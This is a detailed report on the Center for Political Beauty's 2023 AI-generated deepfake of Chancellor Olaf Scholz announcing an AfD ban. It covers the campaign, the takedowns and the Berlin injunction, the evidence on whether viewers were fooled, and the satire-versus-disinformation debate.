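# The Center for Political Beauty's 2023 Deepfake of Olaf Scholz Announcing an AfD Ban

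## The video, its makers and the campaign for an AfD ban

On 27 November 2023 the Zentrum für Politische Schönheit (Center for Political Beauty, ZPS), a Berlin collective of activist artists, published a video in which Olaf Scholz, then Germany's chancellor, seemed to announce that his government would seek a ban on the party Alternative für Deutschland (AfD). The video was a deepfake, made with AI to show Scholz giving a speech he never gave. On 13 February 2024 a Berlin court prohibited it by interim injunction, a quick order that does not finally decide a dispute.

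The AfD is a far-right party that polled between 19 and 22 percent nationwide in 2023. Winters recounts in *The AfD Ban by Center for Political Beauty* that the domestic intelligence authorities had by then classified whole state branches of the party as confirmed right-wing extremist. Germans were increasingly debating a ban, but nobody with the power to apply for one had done so.

### The collective and its earlier actions

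ZPS dates from 2009 and has more than a hundred members, who describe themselves as an "assault troop". They say that "the most useful tool is fiction", which often means posing as somebody else.

In 2017 the group built a small replica of the Berlin Holocaust memorial next door to Björn Höcke, the AfD's leader in Thuringia, who had called the original a "memorial of shame" in a speech in Dresden. ZPS also set up a "civil-society" version of the domestic intelligence service, which purported to watch Höcke with hidden cameras and directional microphones and would disband if he knelt before the memorial and asked for forgiveness. It is uncertain whether anyone really watched him. Höcke went to court. The group's own legal summary, Zentrum für Politische Schönheit's *Die Freiheit der Kunst gegen die Freiheit der Justiz*, reports that the Cologne Regional Court held in 2018 that the action was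 art whether the surveillance was real or staged. The court nevertheless forbade ZPS to publish pictures of Höcke inside his house, according to the summary, because his privacy there took precedence. Prosecutors also investigated the group for attempted coercion and for forming a criminal organisation, but dropped both cases.

Shortly before the federal election of September 2021, ZPS tricked the AfD by posing as a delivery company named Flyerservice Hahn, and about five million of the party's campaign flyers disappeared. The Berlin daily taz reported that the flyers had ended up as waste paper. In January 2022, it reported that police had searched the collective's rooms.

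### How Germany bans a party

Under Article 21 of the German constitution, only the Federal Constitutional Court in Karlsruhe can ban a party, and it cannot open a case by itself. Only the Bundestag (the parliament), the Bundesrat (the chamber in which the state governments sit) and the Federal Government may apply for a ban, so citizens, associations and artists' collectives cannot.

The SPD (2025), Scholz's party, explains the test for a ban and its consequences in training slides for its members. An applicant must show that aims or conduct are directed against the free democratic basic order, the core principles that the constitution protects, and that these are attributable to the party as a whole, not just to some members. If the court agrees, it dissolves the party or a part of it. The party loses its seats and assets, and nobody may found a substitute organisation. There have been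 four such proceedings. The court banned the Socialist Reich Party in 1952 and the Communist Party in 1956. Two attempts to ban the neo-Nazi NPD failed, in 2003 and 2017.

The video's script fits these rules closely. In it, the head of a government that is entitled to apply for a ban announces an application to the right court, which is a large part of why the speech sounds possible.

### What the video contains

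ZPS gave the video the title *Rede an die Nation* ("Speech to the Nation"). According to Friedrichs's *Wenn der Schein trügt*, a teaching unit from the Federal Agency for Civic Education, the group took footage of a real address that Scholz gave in 2022 and replaced the soundtrack with an AI-generated speech in an imitation of his voice. Engleitner's *Berlin District Court grants injunction against distribution of deepfake video* (2024), a legal summary of the later court case, also describes the images as genuine and the voice as artificial. Neither mentions any change to Scholz's mouth. The Decoder's *Deepfake activism*, a news report on the campaign, describes the video as "not perfectly lip-synched", which would fit either no change to his mouth or a partial one.

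The video opens with an imitation of the Chancellery's logo. The fake Scholz then tells his "dear citizens" that the country is under serious threat. He says that right-wing extremism led Germany into the worst catastrophe in human history ninety years ago, and that Germans must now prevent a development like that of 1933. He says he sees obvious efforts against democracy, parliament and the constitution, and will no longer put up with them.

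In the video, the fake Scholz says his government will apply on 2 June 2024 to the Federal Constitutional Court for a ban on the AfD. The date is the fifth anniversary of the death of Walter Lübcke, a politician of the conservative CDU whom a right-wing extremist shot outside his home on the night of 1 to 2 June 2019. The fake Scholz also asks the public to collect evidence of the AfD's unconstitutional activities and upload it to a website, afd-verbot.de ("AfD ban").

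The video ends with a request for money. According to the request, as quoted in *Der falsche Scholzomat* (Reinhardt, 2023), a hostile comment piece in the weekly *Jungle World*, the donations are to finance the ban proceedings, and donors will receive "great gifts from the Federal Government".

A ZPS spokesman told the news site netzpolitik.org that the group wanted to press the real government to finally deal with an AfD ban. Reinhardt thought the purpose was publicity and money.

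Several things made the first version, the one published on 27 November, look official:

- the logo at the start and the federal eagle behind Scholz;
- real footage of the chancellor at a real address, in the manner of his usual videos;
- a voice and a way of speaking close to his own (the government's spokesman, Steffen Hebestreit, found the language "very close to the original", while Reinhardt thought the fake far more eloquent);
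- the absence of any notice of who had made it.

But there were a few signs that the video was fake. Scholz's lips did not match the words, and the supposed government was asking for donations to pay for a court case and offering presents in return, which was hard to take seriously. The website also carried a statement, attributed to the finance minister, Christian Lindner, regretting that he had been unable to find any money in the federal budget for "this portal of the Federal Government". Lindner had a reputation for economic austerity, and the coalition was in a crisis over a hole in its budget. The site also sold lighters on the theme of the ban for 15 euros and T-shirts for 120.

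Not every viewer encountered all of these clues. Anyone watching could see the lips, but only those who stayed to the end reached the donation appeal, and only those who followed the link found Lindner's regrets. People who saw a short extract on social media had little besides the lips to suggest that the video was fake. Winters considers it quickly recognisable as a fake, but the Berlin court came to the opposite view.

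After the government objected, ZPS deleted the first version and uploaded an altered one. Engleitner calls the two "essentially identical", but they differ in the details that mattered to the court.

| | First version | Re-uploaded version |
|---|---|---|
| Footage and voice | Real address, AI-generated voice | The same |
| Federal eagle | Behind Scholz | Absent |
| Credit to the makers | None | "Politische Schönheit Originals", at the start |
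| Background music | None mentioned | Present |
| Lip movement | Out of step with the sound | Out of step with the sound |

### The rest of the campaign

The video was part of a larger operation that included a prison-like cube installed outside the Chancellery in Berlin from 27 to 30 November 2023. Its windows showed oversized AI-generated portraits of four AfD members in hoodies behind bars: Höcke, the party's co-leaders Alice Weidel and Tino Chrupalla, and a member named Uwe Wappler. Loudspeakers played AfD statements that ZPS presented as proof that the party's aims were unconstitutional.

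The Decoder treats this installation as the centrepiece, while Winters sees the website as the centrepiece. The campaign's design supports her view, since the video sent viewers to the website, which stayed open for submissions until 2 June 2024. The site held a file on each AfD member, with their statements, the sources and their political functions. ZPS sorted the statements into five categories of constitutional violation, and an algorithm rated them with up to five stars. One file concerned Marc Jongen, a member of the Bundestag, who had told *Zeit Online* in 2016 that a people's identity combines origin, culture and law and that a passport alone does not make someone German. The algorithm gave this statement four stars, and the file listed it as, among other things, a violation of human dignity and an attempt to expatriate people.

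According to a ZPS press release that Winters cites, the site gathered more than 2,000 pieces of evidence on around 350 people. Neither the number of entries nor a star rating from an unexplained algorithm is a good guide to what a constitutional court would accept. Still, the files were somewhat relevant to the legal test, because an applicant has to attribute hostile aims to the party as a whole, and sourced statements from many of its politicians are one kind of evidence for that.

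ZPS also tried to get evidence from inside the party. On the Friday before the video appeared, it sent a large number of AfD members a letter in the name of the party's federal executive. The letter asked them to submit, through an online form, everything that opponents "could misuse" for ban proceedings: emails, photographs, chat histories. It included step-by-step upload instructions and offered the chance to win a fuel voucher. Philipp Ruch, the founder of ZPS, claimed that this had already produced a "massive" amount of further evidence, but The Decoder reports no figure. According to Winters, right-wing media reported that the party had warned its members in a circular. The AfD made no public comment.

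### A further Scholz video in February 2024

On 2 February 2024, taz published a comment by Johannes Drosdowski on a second fake ZPS video in which Scholz "impressively" warns of the AfD. This video was most likely a new release, and taz probably counted the November video and its re-upload as one. *Wie viel Unwahrheit verträgt die Kunst?* (2023), an article on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog, had already described the re-upload and its opening credit on 15 December, seven weeks before the taz comment.

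The February video was probably not part of the court case either, because the case number, 15 O 579/23, is from 2023 and Engleitner describes only the first version and the altered upload that followed its deletion. It is unclear how the February video differs from the re-upload apart from its date, including whether ZPS wrote a new speech or reworked the old one, and whether it used the 2022 footage again.

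### What became of the demand

The government did not file for a ban on 2 June 2024, the date given in the deepfake. Winters writes that ZPS filed for one with the Federal Constitutional Court that day, but ZPS could not have made a valid application because it is not one of the three bodies allowed to apply. The group may have sent the court a document that had no legal effect as an application. Or the promise in the fictional speech may have been misreported as a real filing, since the dates match and Winters gives no source.

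She also notes, correctly, that debate about a ban intensified after the website went online, but a January 2024 report by the investigative newsroom Correctiv is a more likely cause. It revealed a meeting in Potsdam at which AfD politicians, wealthy businesspeople and right-wing extremists had discussed pressing people with a migration background, including German citizens, to leave the country. In the following weeks 3.6 million people joined more than 1,300 protests, according to Correctiv's *Debatte um AfD-Verbot*. Correctiv has an interest in crediting its own work, but protests on that scale are hard to attribute to an art project.

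As of early December 2026, there is still no application for a ban. In August, n-tv's *Über 1000 Juristen fordern Verbotsverfahren gegen die AfD* (2026) reported an open letter in which at least 1,051 lawyers called for proceedings without delay. Later that month, the defence minister, Boris Pistorius, and the premier of Baden-Württemberg, Cem Özdemir, proposed proceeding only against the party's ethno-nationalist wing, while Chancellor Friedrich Merz called the hurdles for a ban "very, very high". In a May poll, 47 percent of respondents opposed a ban and 38 percent supported one.

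Knauth (2026) reported in *Hamburg: IMK ohne AfD-Beschluss* that the federal and state interior ministers ended a conference in Hamburg on 4 December without agreeing on any next step. Many conservatives want to wait for the Cologne Administrative Court, which has to decide whether domestic intelligence may classify the whole AfD as confirmed right-wing extremist, as the agency did in May 2025. In February 2026, the court largely sided with the party in urgent proceedings. The main hearing is due to begin on 10 March 2027, according to the Bayerische Staatszeitung. Weidel said in Märkische Oderzeitung's *Sie werden es probieren* (2026) that she expects her opponents to apply for a ban in 2027.

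## Takedown demands, platform decisions and the Berlin court order

The government objected to the first version the same week ZPS published it. At a press conference in Berlin, Steffen Hebestreit said the government was looking into legal action, but he spoke mostly about deepfakes in general. According to The Decoder, he warned that the technology could affect public opinion and that hostile powers were trying to use AI to spread false news and create uncertainty. He also said that even large tabloids were using AI fakes in advertising.

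A government spokesperson was blunter on X, in a post Friedrichs quotes: "Such deepfakes are no joke. They stoke uncertainty and are manipulative." Winters attributes a similar worry, that an unlabelled deepfake could unsettle the public, to the Bundestag, but she probably means the government, since her wording is so close to the post's. A ZPS spokesman replied that the government was pettily censoring a work of art when it should have been dealing with an AfD ban.

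### The claim over the government's emblem

The government apparently relied on trademark law to get the video off the platforms. According to the news site netzpolitik.org's *Schlagwort* index of reports on activist pranks, the government had Instagram block the deepfake this way and also reported it to other platforms. Winters identifies the mark as the *Flaggenstab* ("flag stick"), a stylised national flag in the government's official emblem. Instagram must have acted between 27 November and 4 December 2023, because netzpolitik.org reported the block before it reported ZPS's legal response, and Winters's notes date the later report to 4 December.

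A trademark complaint is practical for a government that wants a video removed quickly, because large platforms have a standard procedure for such complaints and a reviewer can check for a protected emblem without deciding whether the video is satire. But the legal basis was uncertain. German trademark law covers only use in the course of trade, and a fake speech by the chancellor does not obviously qualify, although this one asked for donations and the campaign's website sold lighters and T-shirts.

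The obvious remedy for the complaint was to remove the emblem, and ZPS did so at least in part. The re-uploaded version has no federal eagle, but it is unclear whether ZPS also removed the flag stick.

### Deletion, re-upload and a formal warning

Engleitner recounts that ZPS deleted the first version at the government's request but refused when the government demanded that it remove the altered version too. Winters, citing the netzpolitik.org report of 4 December, writes that people could still watch a "slightly modified version" on afd-verbot.de, so the altered version was probably online by that date.

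By 4 December, YouTube had joined Instagram in blocking the video. To contest the blocks, ZPS sent the government an *Abmahnung*, a formal warning letter. In German civil law, such a letter tells the recipient to stop an alleged infringement or face a lawsuit, and it normally comes before a court application. ZPS addressed it to the government rather than the platforms, so it evidently held the government responsible for the blocks.

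On 15 December, ZPS announced that YouTube had restored the video in its original form, according to Verfassungsblog. The claim comes from one party to the dispute, but it is specific, and anyone could have checked it on YouTube that day. It is unclear why YouTube reversed its decision. The warning letter may have had an effect, or YouTube may have reviewed the trademark complaint and found it weak.

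YouTube could not have unblocked a video that ZPS had already deleted, so there were probably several copies. Engleitner notes that the two versions ran on different social networks, so ZPS probably deleted the first version elsewhere and left the blocked upload on YouTube.

### Who removed what

Two later accounts contradict each other on how platforms responded to the government. Friedrichs, writing for the Federal Agency for Civic Education, says that the video circulated until the government got platforms such as YouTube, X and Facebook to block it. *Der Einfluss von Deep Fakes auf Wahlen* (Gehringer, Nehring and Łabuz, 2024), a paper for the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a think tank close to the CDU, says that popular platforms decided not to delete the video, despite the government's urging, until a court told them to three months later.

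The dated evidence looks like this:

| Where | Version | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Probably the first | Instagram blocked it between 27 November and 4 December 2023 | *Schlagwort* |
| YouTube | First | YouTube blocked it by 4 December and restored it by 15 December, according to ZPS | *Schlagwort*, Verfassungsblog |
| X | Unknown | X removed it, date unknown | Friedrichs |
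| Facebook | Unknown | Facebook removed it, date unknown | Friedrichs |
| afd-verbot.de | Re-uploaded | ZPS kept it online from about 4 December and deleted it in February 2024, after the court order | Winters |

For Instagram, the evidence supports Friedrichs's general account, although she does not name that platform. For YouTube, each account is right about a different period. YouTube blocked the first version, as Friedrichs writes, but if ZPS's announcement was accurate, the video was available there again for about two months before the court ruled. Gehringer and colleagues may have had that period in mind. For X and Facebook, the only evidence is Friedrichs's undated statement. The government reported the video to other platforms, but those reports don't show what the platforms decided.

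Gehringer and colleagues are wrong about whom the court addressed. Engleitner, Friedrichs and netzpolitik.org all describe an order against ZPS publishing the video, and none of them mentions an order against a platform. The "three months" is also slightly too long, since the decision came eleven weeks after publication.

These errors matter because the paper argues that political actors in Germany are fairly unprepared for deepfakes and lack adequate ways to respond, and the Scholz video is its most prominent German example. Two large platforms blocked the video within a week of its publication, so it is a poor example of platforms ignoring a government. YouTube's reversal would have supported the argument better.

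### The injunction of 13 February 2024

After ZPS refused to delete the altered version, the government went to court. The application has a 2023 case number, so at least six weeks passed before Berlin Regional Court II granted it on 13 February 2024, which is fairly long for an urgent procedure.

The government's application covered both versions, even though ZPS had deleted the first at the government's request. This is normal in German law, because courts generally presume that someone who has infringed a right once may do it again. Deleting the material is not enough to rebut this presumption. Infringers usually rebut it by signing an undertaking that carries a contractual penalty. In this case the presumption was hardly needed, since the first version seems to have been back on YouTube by mid-December.

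The emblem claim does not appear in Engleitner's account of the decision, which turned on the government's right to its name. The reasoning has four steps:

1. Section 12 of the German Civil Code protects names, and public authorities have this right just as people do. The government could therefore complain that ZPS was passing off an invented speech as an official one.
2. Someone whose name another person infringes can demand that the infringement stop. The basis for this is section 1004 of the code, a rule about property that courts apply to names by analogy.
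3. Freedom of expression or artistic freedom can limit that claim, so the court had to weigh them against the government's right.
4. The court found that the government's right took precedence in any case, and so it left open whether the videos were works of art.

The last step follows from the constitution's stronger protection of artistic freedom, which only other constitutional interests can limit, whereas ordinary laws can limit freedom of expression. If the government wins even when the video is assumed to be art, it would also win if the video were protected only as expression. This reasoning holds only if the court gave the video the full protection of art when it weighed the competing interests. In the government's favor, the court counted the risk that fake news would undermine trust in the government's public relations work and in reporting generally.

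The court's weighing depended on whether viewers could tell that the speech was satire. It held that satire has to be recognisable and that this speech was not. In the first version, the eagle and the close imitation of the chancellor's voice and way of speaking gave the impression of a genuine public address.

The re-uploaded version, without the eagle, was the harder case. The court found that its opening credit, background music and poor lip-sync were not enough to dispel the impression of an official address.

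The court's view is understandable, whether or not one agrees with it. Viewers could see from the credit who had produced the video, but not that the speech was invented, and the credit would have meant little to those who had never heard of the group. Genuine political videos often have music, and bad synchronisation can be a technical fault. The court also thought that ZPS had designed the videos to look official, which probably made it give less weight to small hints that they were not.

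The court added that criticism of political parties remained lawful. It objected to the false presentation of Scholz as the speaker, so ZPS could presumably have published the same script in its own name.

### What the order settled

The court decided on limited evidence because an interim injunction is meant to stop a situation quickly, until there is time for a proper hearing. The applicant only has to make its facts credible, not fully prove them. The order temporarily prohibited ZPS from distributing the video. It did not settle whether the government had a claim or whether the work was art.

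The court also did not rule on the earlier platform blocks or on whether the trademark complaint was valid. People who had saved a copy were not parties to the case. Engleitner reports an order against the video only. The database of AfD statements on afd-verbot.de was a separate matter, although ZPS wrote on the site that Scholz's government "would rather shut down this website" than have a ban examined.

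Winters writes that the courts have prohibited the video since 19 February 2024 and that ZPS therefore deleted it from its website. Engleitner gives 13 February, which is the date of the decision. ZPS most likely received the order on the 19th, since in Germany an applicant normally has to have an injunction formally delivered to the other side before enforcing it. The 19th could also be the day ZPS took the video down. The Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung reported the case on 22 February, and the legal news site Legal Tribune Online did so on 25 February.

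### After the order

ZPS wanted to fight the ban, according to netzpolitik.org's *Schlagwort* index of reports on the Berlin court. Under German procedure, it could object before the same court or appeal to the next higher court, depending on the form of the decision. It could also ask the court to set the government a deadline for starting main proceedings, in which both sides would present full evidence. If ZPS broke the order, the court could fine it up to 250,000 euros for each breach.

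There is no documented sign that any of this happened. Netzpolitik.org covered the platform blocks, the warning letter and the injunction, but as of August 2026 it had listed no later report on the case under either heading. A full second round in court seems unlikely, because an appeal hearing between the chancellor's office and a well-known art collective would probably have attracted press coverage. Disputes of this kind often end quietly, with a letter in which the defendant accepts the interim order as final. ZPS may have sent such a letter, or it may have let the matter rest.

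In October 2024, the government answered an AfD question about legal steps that ministries, agencies and ministers had taken over public statements since the start of the parliamentary term. The reply, the Bundestag's *Juristische Verfolgung öffentlicher Äußerungen durch die Bundesregierung* (2024), lists six cases with their courts and costs, but not the ZPS case.

The AfD later doubted that the list was complete, citing a lawyer who had counted more than ten court defeats for the state on press freedom and free speech in the first nine months of 2024. In the Bundestag's *Juristische Verfolgung medialer Äußerungen durch die Bundesregierung* (2026), the government replied that the list had been complete "in the sense of the question" and that all the lawsuits it had brought in that term had ended before the term did. The government was referring to the lawsuits on its list, so its reply does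 not show that the ZPS case is closed. The government probably left that case out because it regarded it as a dispute about a name, not a statement.

One of the listed cases could have mattered in main proceedings. In April 2024, two months after the ZPS injunction, the Federal Constitutional Court ruled against the development ministry, which had tried to stop the journalist Julian Reichelt from repeating a post on X about German money for the Taliban. According to the government's own summary, the ruling gives freedom of expression more weight when a state institution seeks to protect its public standing. ZPS could have cited this ruling, but there was an important difference: unlike Reichelt, who criticised the government in his own name, it had presented its message as the government's.

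### The Peng case

The Berlin court had dealt with a similar video before. In June 2018, the Peng collective, another group of activist artists, released a film with the Interior Ministry's logo in which the ministry brings refugees to Germany by plane. The ministry had YouTube block the film, and the dispute reached the court in November 2022, when Google, YouTube's owner, contested the block. taz describes the case as a lawsuit by the government against YouTube. By 1 March 2023, taz reported, the court had banned anyone from distributing the film with the ministry's logo. The government's 2024 list also omits this case, although the court heard it during the same parliamentary term. This makes it more likely that the government counts disputes over names and logos separately.

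The government's opponent was YouTube in the Peng case and the artists in the ZPS case. In both cases, YouTube first blocked a video at the government's request and later opposed it, by going to court over Peng's film and by restoring ZPS's.

The two decisions differ most in what they left the artists free to do. According to taz, the Peng ruling was about the film with the logo, which suggests that a version without it would have been acceptable. That ruling came almost nine months before the ZPS video, so ZPS could have read it as a guide to what the law required, and its re-uploaded version did drop the eagle. The court prohibited that version too. A ministry's logo can be cut out of a film, but ZPS could not remove the imitation of Scholz's voice and keep the work, because the imitation was its substance.

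## Evidence on whether viewers believed the video

The Berlin court prohibited the video because it thought viewers would believe the speech was genuine, but there is little evidence on whether they did. The video's reach and influence do not show how many people it deceived, because a video can have a large audience and fool few of them, and it can unsettle people who know it is fake.

### How many people saw it

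Nobody seems to have published a dated view count. According to the OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Video of German Chancellor Sparks Government Alarm* (2023), an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, the "realistic video spread online", but the entry has no figure. It lists the video because false political information can plausibly manipulate public opinion, but it names nobody who was misled.

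Even a reliable view count would be hard to interpret. The video ran in two versions on several platforms, and the blocks interrupted its run on at least two of those platforms. Many people probably first came across it through news reports that called it a fake. The Decoder, for example, linked to it on YouTube under a headline beginning "Deepfake activism". Readers who clicked the link added to the view count, but hardly any of them can have been deceived.

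The number of shares would not show whether viewers believed the video either. People share misinformation they know is untrue if it supports their worldview, according to research that Godulla and Hoffmann (2025) cite in *Ready or not, here I come*, the editorial of a journal issue on synthetic media. Supporters of a ban had a reason to share the video whether or not they thought Scholz had given the speech.

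### The Community Notes of 27 November 2023

The best record of how people reacted on the first day comes from Community Notes (formerly Birdwatch), where X users write corrections to posts and rate each other's corrections. A note appears under a post only when enough raters with differing views find it helpful. *Birdwatch Note* (2023), a page on the site Birdwatch Archive, preserves one from 15:42 UTC (16:42 in Berlin). Its author wrote that the chancellor had not announced a ban on the AfD and that the government's spokesman had confirmed the video was fake.

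At least seven other notes date from the same day. The archive has exact times for three of the eight. The other five survive in records such as Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2023), and their times can be calculated from their identification numbers, because X encodes the moment of creation in each number. The same calculation gives the correct second for the three notes with recorded times.

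| Time (UTC) | What the author wrote | Wanted a correction? |
|---|---|---|
| 10:37 | No note needed; "clearly recognisable satire" | No |
| 11:51 | Scholz has announced no ban; a ZPS campaign is using his official symbols deceptively; the Federal Constitutional Court decides on bans | Yes |
| 11:56 | Almost the same, but with his voice as well as the symbols | Yes |
| 13:06 | Scholz has never said "The AfD will be banned"; the video is computer-generated | Yes |
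| 13:06 | None of the statements is true; this is a satirical campaign | Yes |
| 15:42 | Scholz has announced no ban; the government's spokesman confirms that the video is fake | Yes |
| 16:54 | ZPS is a well-known satire group; satire this obvious needs no note | No |
| 17:35 | "Obviously, Olaf is fake" | No |

The last three notes concern the same post, probably ZPS's own, which went up at 07:35 UTC by the same calculation. The earliest surviving note, written three hours later, was an argument against a correction, so somebody had probably already proposed one. By 11:51, users could link to a report by the news agency dpa about a "satirical action" outside the Chancellery, and the government spokesman's post on X followed at 13:00. By early afternoon in Berlin, anyone who looked for news of the supposed ban could therefore have found out that the speech was fake. In the morning, viewers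 had little to go on apart from the video and the name of the account.

A note shows that its writer thought a correction was needed, but not that any reader was fooled. The people who wrote these notes clearly were not. The five who wanted a correction may have seen people falling for the video or only feared that people would. They may also have objected to the use of official symbols on principle.

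The note writers also filled in a questionnaire. The 15:42 note has "factual error" and "manipulated media" ticked, but the box for misleading satire is empty. The two later notes, which Birdwatch Archive and the same site preserve, have "clearly satire" ticked. In all three records, the field for how believable the post is is blank.

One of the notes from 13:06 in Birdwatch Archive is the closest thing to evidence that the video deceived anyone. Its author quoted the sentence "The AfD will be banned", denied that Scholz had ever said it, and separately mentioned that a deepfake was circulating. The note seems to answer a post that repeated the announcement as fact. But the archive's record of the note does not include the post, which could just as well have been a joke or ZPS's own publicity.

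Raters also disagreed about the 11:51 note. Birdwatch Archive records show that one user rated it unhelpful at 17:39 and another rated it helpful at 21:04. The archive also shows that the two notes from 13:06 each had a "helpful" rating by 13:20, but both ratings came from the same user.

The 15:42 note kept the status "needs more ratings" even after receiving 23 ratings. The two notes opposing it also kept that status, so X probably never showed any of the three to ordinary readers of the post. The surviving records for the other five notes cover individual ratings and do not show whether X ever displayed the notes.

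### The interviews at the University of Twente

Von Eynern (2024) showed people the video and interviewed them about it for *Olaf Scholz Deepfake*, a bachelor's thesis at the University of Twente in the Netherlands. The interviews were semi-structured, meaning that the interviewer had a list of topics but could follow up on answers. They covered whether participants first thought the video was authentic, how they responded on learning that it was a deepfake, and what they thought such videos mean for public trust.

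Von Eynern found that people with higher digital literacy and a habit of critical thinking recognised the fake more easily. Stronger political bias made people more vulnerable to deception, and trust in public institutions also influenced people's first judgement. When they learned that the video was fake, their emotional responses ranged from indifference to fear.

These findings suggest that at least some participants thought the speech was real or were unsure about it, since otherwise there would have been little difference to explain. They are the most direct evidence that the video could deceive viewers, but weak evidence of how often it did. The abstract does not include the number of participants or how many were deceived, and interview studies of this kind are usually small and do not use random samples.

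The setting could also have biased the result in either direction. An interviewer who asks whether a video is authentic makes people suspicious, and by 2024 some participants may have heard of the fake Scholz speech in the news. Both would make the fake easier to recognise than it was on the morning of 27 November. But a participant who watches the video in an interview may not see which account posted it, and cannot check whether any newspaper has reported the ban.

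Interviews cannot separate the causes either. Digital literacy tends to go together with age, education and how closely people follow politics, and someone who already knew ZPS from the Höcke memorial would have recognised the video without any technical skill. "Political bias" is also ambiguous. A supporter of a ban might believe the announcement because they welcome it, and an AfD voter might believe it because it confirms what the party says about the government. Von Eynern does not specify in the abstract which of these occurred.

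### What research on other deepfakes adds

Larger studies of other videos support parts of this account. Godulla and Hoffmann report that numerous studies have found that people struggle to tell deepfakes from real recordings, even with detection software. They also cite Barari and colleagues (2025) and Hameleers and colleagues (2024), who found that viewers consider misleading deepfakes more credible when the content seems plausible. What seems plausible depends on what viewers already think, which fits the role of political bias in the Twente interviews.

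The plausibility of the Scholz speech is debatable. The script got the procedure right, but Scholz was an unlikely person to announce a ban. Reinhardt thought that Scholz's eagerness to act in the speech should have made anyone who had followed his career suspicious. Someone with only a vague idea of the chancellor and a strong opinion of the AfD would have had less reason to doubt it.

Survey data are a poor substitute for testing whether viewers believed the video. In an undated survey by IU, a private German university, 15.0 percent of respondents said they had at some point believed a deepfake about current events that later turned out to be fake. Younger people reported this more often than older people, which may mean that they see more deepfakes or that they more often learn the truth afterwards. More than a quarter of respondents could not answer the survey's questions on fake news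 and deepfakes with any certainty. The 15 percent figure covers every such deepfake that respondents could remember, not just this one, and leaves out people who never found out they had been fooled.

Researchers could test directly whether viewers believed the video by randomly assigning people who had never heard of it to watch the first version, the re-uploaded version or a genuine address by Scholz. They would then ask what the chancellor had announced, without mentioning fakes. This would show how many viewers each version deceived and whether the opening credit made a difference. No such experiment with the ZPS video appears to have been published, and it would be harder to run one now that the case is in school materials.

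A worksheet from the bpb, Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education, asks pupils why the video might have seemed convincing and which elements could have led people to think it was real. These are reasonable questions for a lesson, but they invite pupils to assume that the video deceived people, and nobody has measured whether it did.

### Whether it changed beliefs or trust

Anyone who believed the speech probably did not believe it for long. A government application to ban a party polling at around a fifth of the vote would have led every news programme in the country that evening. Viewers who followed the news at all would have noticed that no such story appeared, or seen a report on the fake. A lasting false belief is most likely among people who saw an extract and then paid no further attention to the subject, and neither the notes nor the newspapers would have reached them.

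A deepfake's effect on trust does not depend on deception. According to Godulla and Hoffmann, several studies have found that encountering deepfakes leaves audiences uncertain and reduces their trust in journalism. A viewer who recognised the fake Scholz at once could still have wondered whether the next video of a politician was real. The government's complaint that such deepfakes "stoke uncertainty" is closer to this concern than to a claim that people believed in the ban.

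The only finding on the ZPS video itself is von Eynern's conclusion that deepfakes significantly affect public trust. It rests on interviews with people who had just learned that a video they had watched was fake. Their concern about trust in media and institutions was presumably sincere, but the interviews did not measure whether trust fell. That would require asking the same people before and after they watched the video, or comparing them with people who had not seen it. Nobody seems to have done this in Germany in November 2023.

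*Rechtliche und gesellschaftliche Herausforderungen und Potenziale von Deepfakes* (2026), a technology assessment for the German parliament (Deutscher Bundestag), concludes that there is still little research on the spread of deepfakes in general or on their effects on individuals and society.

### How the technology has changed since 2023

Findings about this video, in which the lips don't match the speech, will not easily apply to newer ones. The same parliamentary assessment describes the technology as producing ever better results with ever less effort. The German media education association GMK (2026) identifies the release of Google's video generator Veo 3 in mid-2025 as the turning point, after which AI-made videos, including deepfakes, appeared in large numbers on the major platforms.

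A remake today would probably have lip movements that match the audio, removing the one clue that every viewer of the original could see. Its viewers would also have far more experience of AI videos. The remake would probably fool more people than the original did, but more people would probably also doubt a real address.

### The court's viewer and the commentators'

Engleitner mentions no survey or witness evidence behind the court's view that viewers could not recognise the satire, and the urgent procedure left little opportunity to present any. German judges commonly decide for themselves how an ordinary person would understand a publication. The finding is therefore a legal assessment of the impression the video gives, and it could be right even if most actual viewers recognised the satire.

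Commentators who found the fake obvious had no better evidence. Reinhardt wrote that people who did not notice the forgery were beyond help. Winters relied only on the lips and thought the images, articulation and voice seemed authentic. Someone who listened to the speech without watching would have missed her clue. Both also knew when they wrote that ZPS had made the video, and people who know the answer tend to overestimate how easily others would find it.

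The interviews are consistent with the video being obviously fake to politically informed people who are used to the internet, and less obviously so to others. If so, the commentators were mostly right about people like themselves, and the court was right that some viewers would be misled, though how many is unknown.

Evidence is most limited for the re-uploaded version. The notes of 27 November almost certainly all concern the first version, and von Eynern does not specify in the abstract which version participants saw. No audience evidence therefore clearly supports or contradicts the court's finding on the re-uploaded version.

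## The dispute over satire and disinformation

Little is known about what viewers believed, so most of the argument over the video has been about principle, specifically whether artists may fake a speech by a chancellor and let people think it is real.

### The positions

ZPS regards the removal of the video as censorship of a work of art. Winters largely agrees and writes that the campaign is "on the verge of censorship". The German constitution's ban on censorship is narrower. It covers only state checks on works before publication, and ZPS published the video without such a check. The charge fits the first week better than the court order, because the government used a trademark complaint to have a political video blocked before a judge had reviewed it.

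The government's case does not depend on what ZPS intended. Reinhardt quotes Hebestreit as saying that such simulations make it harder and harder to tell real from fake. Hebestreit added that the government could not set up a "ministry of truth" to rule on what is correct. The government's claim over its name does not require one, since the government only has to know whether the chancellor gave the speech.

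The government complained that viewers could not tell whether Scholz had applied for a ban. ZPS could reply that it intended the uncertainty, since its members, according to Winters, see resistance as an art that has to "hurt, irritate, and unsettle". But the unsettling question that serves the group's purposes is why Scholz had not applied for one.

A Verfassungsblog essay of 15 December 2023 concludes that a ban on distributing the video would probably be a proportionate limit on artistic freedom. Under German law, a proportionate measure must be suitable, necessary and fair when the competing interests are weighed. The case for a ban is weakest on necessity, because a court could in theory require a clear label instead. But in practice, German injunctions prohibit a specific form of publication and anything essentially the same, so a clearly labelled version might well have fallen outside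 the order.

Some of the sharpest criticism came from the left. Reinhardt saw the action as self-marketing and recommended ignoring the group in future. He cited what he described as its earlier attempt to sell paperweights containing ash from Holocaust victims. The lighters and T-shirts lend some support to the charge of self-marketing, but an artist can want both money and a party ban, and a commercial motive does not determine whether a work is deceptive. Reinhardt's complaint also conflicts with the government's, since he thought nobody could take the video seriously.

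In a taz article headlined "Nur kein falscher Scholz" ("Just not a fake Scholz"), Drosdowski objected to the February 2024 video because it was not real.

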